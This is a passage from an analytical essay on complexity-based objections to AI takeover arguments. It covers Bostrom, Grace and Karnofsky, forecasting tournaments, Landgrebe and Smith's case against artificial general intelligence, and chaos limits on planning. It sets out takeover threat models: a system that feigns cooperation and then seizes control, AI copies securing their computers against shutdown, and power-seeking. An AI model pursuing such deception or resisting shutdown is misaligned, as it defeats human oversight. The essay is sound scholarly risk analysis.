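# Complexity objections to AI takeover, and what each side needs to show

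## The takeover argument and the premises that complexity objections deny

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions and resources, and people cannot reverse this. The result could be human extinction, or a world in which people live comfortably but can no longer change who or what governs them. Some researchers and philosophers think a takeover could happen within decades. Others reject the idea for many reasons, and some of them raise complexity objections, arguing that minds, societies and economies have too many interacting parts for any machine to copy, predict or steer well enough to seize control.

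"Too complex" can mean several things, though, and an objection that would sink one part of the takeover argument may leave the rest afloat.

### The four premises

Versions of the argument differ, but most rest on four premises:

1. AI systems will far exceed people at the cognitive tasks that matter for gaining power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Systems with that superiority could turn it into a decisive advantage in the real world, meaning a lead large enough to win against everyone else's combined resistance, including resistance that uses AI.
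3. Some of these systems would seek power against human wishes.
4. People would fail to prevent the attempt or to stop it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described how a machine much smarter than people might gain a decisive advantage, and argued that systems with very different final goals would share an interest in gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. He called this instrumental convergence. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) focuses on how capable AI systems could win, and argues that they wouldn't need superhuman intelligence if enough systems of roughly human ability worked together. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the case into a chain of claims and gives each a probability, so readers can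 see how far doubting one claim lowers the overall probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are the most confident of the group.

The most useful version of the takeover argument for sorting objections comes from Katja Grace, who doubts it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reconstructs the argument in three parts. First, any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Second, the outcomes such systems want would probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, a set of badly motivated systems, on the scale likely to occur, could take control of the future, either rapidly, through new technology, scheming or self-improvement, or gradually, by accumulating power and resources that their greater intelligence makes easier to get.

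The parts about goals correspond to premise 3. The last part combines superior ability, decisive advantage and failed resistance, and nearly all of the complexity critics' objections apply to it. Grace found gaps in every part and still concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but saw no way to conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

### What complexity means here

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to derive from them. In motorway traffic, for example, each driver follows simple habits, yet jams can form without an accident.

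Chaos has a narrower meaning than complexity. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially until a forecast is no better than a guess from historical averages. For example, two leaves that fall side by side into a fast stream can end up on opposite banks. A system with very few parts can be chaotic, and a complex system can have averages that hardly change from year to year, so showing that an economy is complex does not by itself show that nobody can forecast it.

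Irreducible error is the part of a forecast's error that no skill or data available in practice could remove. The best forecast for a fair coin toss is a 50% chance of heads. That forecast is off by 50 percentage points on every toss, and a superintelligence that couldn't measure the throw would do no better.

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has none, Grace notes, because no machine can win more often than the best human players. Headroom can also be small because a task is too hard. Grace's example is the weather, which AI probably cannot predict much further ahead than people can. Grace expects plenty of headroom where people use clumsy methods (mental arithmetic before calculators), where thinking time limits how fast the work gets done, and in contests, where the value of playing better depends on the opponent.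 In 2022, Grace considered it an open question how much headroom there is in the domains that matter for power, but guessed "a lot".

Feedback control means steering by observing results and correcting often, without predicting the whole course. A cyclist can stay upright without being able to predict the gusts and potholes in the next mile. This matters a great deal to the dispute because proving that nobody can predict a system far ahead does not prove that nobody can steer it.

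### Three routes and the foresight each needs

In the route most people picture, one system out-plans everyone. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single system behaves cooperatively and then suddenly stages a hostile takeover. Such a system would have to hide its intentions and anticipate, over many steps, how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond. It could not rely heavily on feedback control, since its first visible mistake might lead people to switch it off. This route therefore needs the most long-range prediction of the three. A system with a sufficiently terrible weapon would be an exception, because it would have less need to forecast politics, and Grace's reconstruction allows for highly destructive ideas within reach of minds only mildly better than ours.

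Grace also doubts that one mind, even a somewhat superhuman one, could match the output of a society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted scientist.

In Karnofsky's route to takeover, AI systems win by number and speed. Developers can copy a trained system, and the copies can work quickly and without rest. A force that greatly outnumbers its opponent can try several approaches at once, absorb the failures and learn from them, so it does not have to foresee each battle. This is feedback control on a large scale. The copies would still need some foresight to cooperate and to secure their computers before people cut the power, but this route depends mostly on quantities. Grace reasons that if all the AI systems in the world together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably could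 not take over, and that if they matched a million present-day civilisations, they probably could. The share of their labour that the systems could direct to their own ends, away from the work people gave them, matters as much as the total.

A gradual handover of control to AI systems needs almost no long-range prediction. Nobody has to plan it, so limits on planning don't rule it out. Companies, governments and armies pass decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster or more cheaply, and each transfer makes sense on its own. At some point taking the decisions back becomes impractical. Amadori and colleagues describe AI systems replacing people across economic, political and social functions until the AI systems are in control.

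Ownership is the weak point of the handover route. AI systems do not generally draw wages, hold property or vote, and Grace points out that their economic usefulness need not give them power if the proceeds of their work go to human owners. This is a good reply as long as owners can follow and overrule what their systems decide, but if they can do neither, ownership gives them little control.

### Which premise each objection denies

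The most ambitious objection is that minds are too complex to build, which denies premise 1. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend it on mathematical grounds. If it is correct, it rules out every route to AI takeover.

A second group of critics grants that AI may become extremely capable but denies premise 2. They argue that the world is so complex that extra intelligence soon stops helping, because chaos and irreducible error limit what any planner can foresee. In the world Grace describes, schemes only slightly more elaborate than today's are feasible, people soon get better at resisting better advertising, and incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence attorneys. This objection seriously weakens the case for takeover by out-planning, but it weakens the case for victory by numbers less and the case for gradual handover very little.

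Even where the complexity objection is strongest, it has a gap, because the outcome of a contest depends on relative ability. If irreducible error stops everyone from seeing more than three moves ahead, a player who sees three still beats a player who sees two. To deny that an AI could gain a decisive advantage, a critic therefore has to show both that prediction has a limit and that people, with whatever tools they have, are already close to it.

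The remaining objection is that power comes from institutions and tools rather than individual minds. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the stone age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America who can order drinks and furniture from overseas. Bob's power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from the society that lets him use them. By the same reasoning, a very intelligent AI system would gain only as much power as its access, legal rights and social position allowed, and people could withhold all of these. This bears on premise 2, and also on premise 4, because people resisting the AI would have institutions behind them and AI tools of their own. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, and separately Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made arguments of this kind. Their arguments are close to what Amadori and colleagues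 call the replacement doctrine, a broad group of views on which AI will automate much work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

The example of Alice and Bob does not settle the matter in the critics' favour, and Grace does not claim that it does. AI systems can read most of what people have written down, and Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people both at extracting that knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation, AI systems may therefore have the advantage.

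Premise 3 lies mostly outside the complexity dispute, because it concerns whether training produces systems with dangerous goals. Someone could think the world is too unpredictable for a takeover to succeed and still expect AI systems to attempt one. But complexity could weaken their motive by making takeover harder. Many goals would be easier to achieve for someone who controlled everything, but as Grace remarks, people looking for romance don't try to conquer the universe first, because conquest is far too difficult. If complexity keeps it that difficult for AI systems too, fewer of them would have a reason to try.

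### How far apart informed people are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people who consistently rank among the best in forecasting contests) forecast threats to humanity. From June to October they discussed one another's reasoning and had incentives to write persuasive arguments. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction through AI at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the difference between the two groups.

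Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%; AI reached that level in July 2025. This counts against relying on superforecasters to doubt premise 1, but it is much weaker evidence about takeover. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk.

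*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports an adversarial collaboration that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 to find out why argument had moved so few people. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly through the funder Open Philanthropy and its contacts. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

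Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts credited the response of governments and the public to recent AI advances, rather than anything the sceptics had told them. Each side could state the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The sceptics stressed that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time. One concerned participant replied that avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right.

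Rosenberg and colleagues then ranked questions about possible developments before 2030 by how much each answer would shift a person's forecast, weighted by how likely that answer was. The table gives some of the highest-ranked questions for each side.

| Question, to be settled by about 2030 | Side | That side's median chance of "yes" | Median forecast of catastrophe if "yes" | If "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
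| Does the median superforecaster put AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more? | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Do top superforecasters think it over 90% likely that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Do evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| The same question | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
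| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Do two major powers declare war on each other for a year or more? | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Is there an in-principle solution to alignment that experts accept? | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |

Each figure is a separate median, so averaging a group's rows does not give exactly that group's overall forecast. In the last row, "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

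The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about replication and shutdown was the best for bringing the two sides together, but it would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. This is partly because a person whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So strong sceptics will nearly always expect to remain sceptical, whatever the question.

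The participants also considered a question about AI's skill at forecasting, which is closer to the complexity dispute than most. The answer made little difference to either group's estimates. The concerned group's median was 26% if the answer was yes and 21% if it was no, and the sceptics' figures were 0.2% and 0.1%. These ten-minute estimates deserve little weight individually, but they give no sign that the groups' dispute depended on how well machines can predict the world.

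Both 2023 groups also thought that powerful AI would probably be built. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Forecasts are similar in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where the median expert and the median superforecaster both put 80% on artificial general intelligence before 2100, defined as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of their labour. Very few of these people can believe that minds are too complex to build. The 2023 groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The last three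 fall under premises 2, 3 and 4.

Estimates of the danger also depend heavily on who answers and what they assume. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate near 50% among people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. It contrasts this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose estimates of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

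Most of these questions concern mass death, but a takeover could leave billions of people alive and the economy growing. For this reason, one concerned participant in the 2023 project lowered their forecast of catastrophe and moved some of the probability to takeover. The project's closest question to takeover was when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the primary force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

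## The argument that minds are too complex to build

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reject premise 1 of the takeover argument. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence) is mathematically impossible.

Their argument has four steps:

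1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and nervous system.
2. Computers can run only mathematical models, and nobody can make a mathematical model of a complex system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. The only way to engineer intelligence at the human level is to emulate the human system in software.
4. So no machine will equal human intelligence, and none will rule the world.

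Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so their argument does not depend on a soul. They think the mind is a physical process, but one that mathematics cannot capture.

### What they mean by a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as clockwork, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Their book gives seven properties of complex systems, each of which they see as an obstacle to modelling:

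- The system evolves. Parts come and go and new kinds of part appear, so a model fitted to the old parts goes out of date.
- Its parts interact in ways that depend on what they are. One law of gravity covers every planet, but the proteins in a cell do different jobs and can change jobs.
- Several physical forces act at once, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can model the combination exactly.
- It is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages don't reveal what a single case will do over time.
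- Energy keeps flowing through it, as food does through an animal, so it doesn't settle into an equilibrium that would be easy to describe.
- Its behaviour depends on context, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- It is chaotic, so detailed long-range forecasts of it fail.

Non-ergodicity matters most to Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine learning. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) illustrates it with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But someone who keeps playing will have about as many bad rounds as good ones, and so will lose about 10% every two rounds, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero, while a lucky few win enough to raise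 the average.

A machine-learning system adjusts itself until it makes few errors on a sample of past data. If f is the system and ℓ measures the size of an error, the average error on n examples is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). In statistical theory, this average estimates the system's error on new data, provided the new data come from the same distribution as the old. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people keep producing situations unlike any in the sample, and that low error in training therefore guarantees nothing about later performance.

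That is true, but a system without a guarantee may still work. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and a program of a few lines simulates it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the example is too simple to carry over to real complex systems, but then their argument must depend on something besides non-ergodicity.

People also learn from a limited past. Landgrebe and Smith say the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which they call intelligence. That describes an ability but doesn't show why a machine couldn't have it. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon poses a dilemma about "coping" with things like storms and markets. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of them, people don't cope. If it means getting by with rough approximations, a computer might do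 that too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon attacked was flawed, but denied that it was theirs.

### Impossible, or only impossible so far

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, examines the book premise by premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He finds that it claims both that no mathematics known today can model complex systems well enough and, more strongly, that no mathematics ever could. The book's conclusion depends on the second claim, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first.

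Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, yet they derive no contradiction of their own. They point instead to the failures of existing methods and to the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

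Walid Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. But he makes the same objection, that "never" is a very long time and someone may develop new mathematics. In their 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes. This is a forecast about mathematicians rather than a proof, though it may be right.

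Landgrebe and Smith do better against people who claim to have proved that a mind can be built. One such argument starts from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the governing equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings they exchange energy with. Others cite the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem gives no method for finding the right network and assumes a fixed function to approximate. Both replies are sound, but they don't show that building a mind is impossible.

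Saba's other objection is stronger, because it applies even if the new mathematics is never developed. People can build things that they can't model. A LISP program can rewrite itself as it runs, and no general method predicts what such programs will do, yet they run on ordinary computers. Language models are a more familiar example. Their makers choose a network and a training procedure, then test the result to find out what it can do, without needing to write equations for its answers first.

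### Copying a brain and matching what it does

The argument depends most on its third step, that emulating the human system is the only way, and this step has the least support. Rapaport separates simulation, which produces the same outputs by any method, from emulation, which reproduces the process behind them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. Most AI researchers want the outputs. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do.

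They also set a very high standard for success, wanting self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport asks only whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, whose reliability has no such proof. He adds that any model has to leave things out, and that an agent that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

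Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot handles a situation it has never met. But they do allow partial success in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), where they compare the best that machines can do to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. The comparison is awkward for them because weather forecasts are useful. They need to show that partial models of human abilities will always be too poor to matter, and whether they can depends on the ability and on how good the models get.

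In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument and extend it to language models such as ChatGPT, which they regard as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. They add a discussion of practical intelligence, or knowing how as opposed to knowing that. In the 2026 restatement they say that this kind of intelligence works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever collect data to train a machine in it. They count language models among the partial models, and give mostly correct syntax as an example of what such models capture.

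Mostly correct syntax is a strange thing to single out in 2026. According to Rapaport, the book treats mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and predicts that nobody could gather enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout a conversation. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judged that language models had already mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that the models understand nothing, but a system that talks, plans and writes software has the same effects on the world whether or not it understands any of it.

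Matching outputs has limits. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It would imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain that produced it. So a model that copies someone's outputs may be a bad guide to that person and still be very good at the tasks its makers trained it for.

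Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that AI systems are as capable as their test scores suggest. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which top systems had scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, came out, leading models scored only about 23% on it, though its problems were also longer and harder.

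Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a compromised test "does not show that capability is absent". Better evidence would come from problems that nobody had solved when the model was trained.

### Chaos and the worm with 302 neurons

Chaos is a more specific reason to doubt that anyone could copy a brain. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), single neurons and networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and predictably in others. Where they are chaotic, small errors typically multiply in less than a second, so in those respects even the most accurate copy physically possible would soon diverge from the original. If chaos operates at every scale, from molecules upwards, the copy could not safely leave out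 any level of detail.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to upload a particular mind, and for the idea that an AI could manipulate someone by running a copy of them and testing what to say. But an artificial mind doesn't have to match a particular brain's activity over time to be intelligent. Simon compares this to modeling hurricanes. A model can fail to predict where one hurricane will land and still produce storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, if a few molecules in a person's brain had started the morning in different places, the neurons might be firing in a different pattern by lunchtime, but the person would be no less intelligent.

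AI Impacts mentions two ways chaos could matter more. The range of things a brain is likely to do might shift chaotically, which would make even statistical imitation difficult. Or the brain might use chaos to amplify quantum effects that an ordinary computer can't reproduce, though nearly all neuroscientists think nothing in the brain requires quantum mechanics.

Sceptics of brain emulation often cite *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have known since 1986 how they connect. Yet AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that nobody had made a simulation that behaves like the worm, which it attributed partly to a lack of funding.

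There has been progress since then, but less than some demonstrations suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the worm's wiring, with a simulated body attached, now reproduce specific behaviours, which is well short of emulating the whole animal. The main obstacle they describe is missing data. Researchers very rarely have wiring and activity data from the same individual, and a wiring diagram usually lacks the molecular detail that determines how each connection works. Most models also leave out the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. The Transmitter's *Whole brain bottom up neuroscience the time for it is now* describes the same problem for the worm, where existing datasets are too small and come from different animals.

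A lifelike simulation can also be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, but a worm has no legs, so the walking could not have come from its wiring. The researchers call their creation "biologically meaningless". A new wiring diagram of the male fruit fly led to similar confusion. After its release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, and Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber player had been overtrained on one track and made little use of its visual input. Running a complete loop from sensation to movement through an intact wiring diagram is still a research problem.

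Nobody has emulated even a worm, which is good evidence that human brain emulation is a long way off. It is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, since researchers still lack the measurements that a proper attempt would need. It is weaker still as evidence against other kinds of AI. Training got the sphinx to walk without reproducing the biology, and most AI developers are trying to do the same with other behaviour.

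### What the proofs of autumn 2026 refute

In 2022 the University at Buffalo reported Landgrebe and Smith's view that nobody could build a machine that rivals a crow's cognitive performance. In 2026, AI systems were settling problems that human mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If a widely held assumption about hard problems is true, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In December an internal Anthropic model built a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional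 spaces (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). Two days later OpenAI followed with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

The complaints about benchmarks don't apply here. No model could have memorised these answers, because nobody had them, and proof-checking software makes it unlikely that a fluent but wrong argument would pass. In their restatement, dated 9 October, three days after the first of these results, Landgrebe and Smith discuss benchmarks at length but none of the proofs. They predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences "that are absent from their training material", which has already proved false in mathematics.

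The three results also count against the claim that emulation is the only way to build human intelligence, at least for mathematics, because nobody gave these systems a model of a mathematician's brain. The proofs weaken the appeal to the limits of the human mind too, since people no longer have to invent all the new mathematics themselves. However, none of the results supplies a mathematics of complex systems, and they don't affect the first two steps of the argument, that the brain is a complex system and that nobody has modelled one.

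Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a special case. Smith told the University at Buffalo in 2022 that machine learning could outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", and mathematics with a proof checker fits that description better than almost anything else. A crow has to find food, avoid cats and remember where it hid things, with no equivalent of a proof checker to tell it whether it is right. If rivalling a crow means coping with all that, a proof about four-dimensional spheres doesn't show that a machine can do it. Landgrebe and Smith could also say that producing a proof after much trial and error isn't intelligence in their sense, which requires an adequate response without preparation, though that definition would exclude most human research as well.

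For the takeover argument, the proofs support premise 1 where power depends on research of this kind. They are much weaker evidence about strategy or persuasion, or about long practical projects in which nobody can check each step.

### Ruling without general intelligence

Machines could still come to rule even if Landgrebe and Smith were right that no machine will ever match the whole of human intelligence. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, accepts their case against general intelligence but rejects their conclusion, because technology's effects on people matter as much as its capabilities. The anonymous reviewer in *Your Book Review* adds that people already run a growing share of their affairs through software they can't interpret, and that even without general intelligence, decisions could start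 moving faster than people can follow. This is the gradual handover again, and it requires only machines that are good at particular jobs.

The faster routes don't need a complete mind either. AI Impacts points out that an AI system could transform the world without being fully general. A system that was very bad at looking after children could still be better than any person at finding flaws in software, and many copies of it would share both the strength and the weakness. Whether such a system could take over depends on whether its abilities are the ones that bring power, and whether people can exploit its weaknesses.

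Landgrebe and Smith's remaining defence is that machines have no will. They argue that nobody can model a will mathematically, so no machine will ever have one, and they regard a will as a precondition for seeking power. This moves the dispute from premise 1 to premise 3. A gradual handover doesn't require the machine to have a will, since people do the handing over. On the other routes, a machine without a will would still be dangerous if it pursued resources as consistently as a chess program plays to win. A chess program has no will in their sense, but it defends its king and takes its opponent's pieces because its makers built it to win. Such a machine wouldn't need to be good at everything people do, either. Rapaport remarks that an AI which failed to understand a pun might still "rule the world".

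## What chaos and computational hardness prove about planning

Suppose machines come to exceed people at research, strategy and persuasion, as premise 1 of the takeover argument requires. Premise 2 could still be false if the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence hardly improves anyone's plans. Critics can draw on two areas of mathematics to argue this. Chaos theory shows that there are limits to how far ahead anyone can forecast some systems. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems take, suggests that for many planning problems, nobody can reliably find the best solution in time to use it. The mathematics is sound, so the disagreement is over how much real planning it applies to.

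Chaos rules out one kind of AI takeover story. AI Impacts describes an AI in a box that says something to a human visitor, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could understand and that ends in tiny factories that can kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because somewhere in the chain a chaotic process would turn an unmeasurably small difference into a large one. But AI Impacts adds that few people's concern about AI depends on such a story.

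### Pinball and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error δ in measuring the starting state grows to roughly δe^(λt) after time t. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some larger size Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

T is how far ahead the forecast stays useful, δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a larger λ means a shorter horizon. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) gives the same formula with an extra constant. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold improvement in measurement adds only the same fixed amount to T.

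Pinball shows how quickly small errors in prediction can grow. Suppose a frictionless table has three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm and separated from its neighbours by a gap L of at least 5 cm. A player knows the ball's path to within a small distance d. Two paths that far apart hit the curved bumper at points where its surface faces directions at least d/R apart in angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next bumper, the two paths are at least 2(L/R)d apart. Here that is 5d, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

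λ is ln 5 per bounce, or about 1.61. If the forecast fails once the error reaches 2 cm, when the ball might miss the bumper altogether, a player who knows the path to within a tenth of a millimetre can forecast ln(200)/ln(5), or about 3.3 bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, adds ln(1,000,000)/ln(5), or about 8.6 bounces, for a total of roughly 12. Quantum mechanics blocks much further improvement, because pinning down the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Thinking harder doesn't help either, because the difficulty is in measuring the ball's path, not in working out the geometry.

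AI Impacts compares three games that leave different amounts of room for improvement. Tic-tac-toe leaves none, as Grace noted, while chess leaves plenty, and the best machine has been better than the best person since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, so a better mind gains little by forecasting the ball's path. Even so, AI Impacts allows that a machine could beat people at pinball without forecasting better, by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

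Calling a system chaotic also tells us little about how far ahead it can be forecast until someone estimates λ. AI Impacts notes that the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but errors there would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow noticeably, so chaos puts no practical limit on forecasting it. Markets and food webs seem likely to be chaotic, but this is hard to prove. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, describe the Lyapunov exponent as a classical guide to how far ahead people can forecast, but they warn that noise, outside disturbances and model errors also worsen real forecasts. A critic who appeals to chaos in the economy therefore can't just plug figures into the formula and has to argue by analogy with systems that physicists have measured.

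### What AI has done to the weather forecast

The weather is the best measured of those systems. Forecasters have long held that nobody can predict its day-to-day details more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces this limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Predictability already falls rapidly after about ten days, according to *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026).

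In one respect, the atmosphere is harder to predict than pinball. A pinball error grows fivefold per bounce whether it starts as wide as a hair or as an atom. In the atmosphere, errors in small swirls grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread from small scales to large ones. In the formula, λ rises as δ shrinks. Better measurements therefore add less and less prediction time, and the total never passes a finite limit. Meteorologists call this the "real butterfly effect".

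AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of records to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, they use their own output as the next starting point. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, with far less computing. Sceptics had long doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one estimate put the records needed at 10³⁰ years. That estimate is a reason to be cautious about relying on other calculations that a forecast is hopeless.

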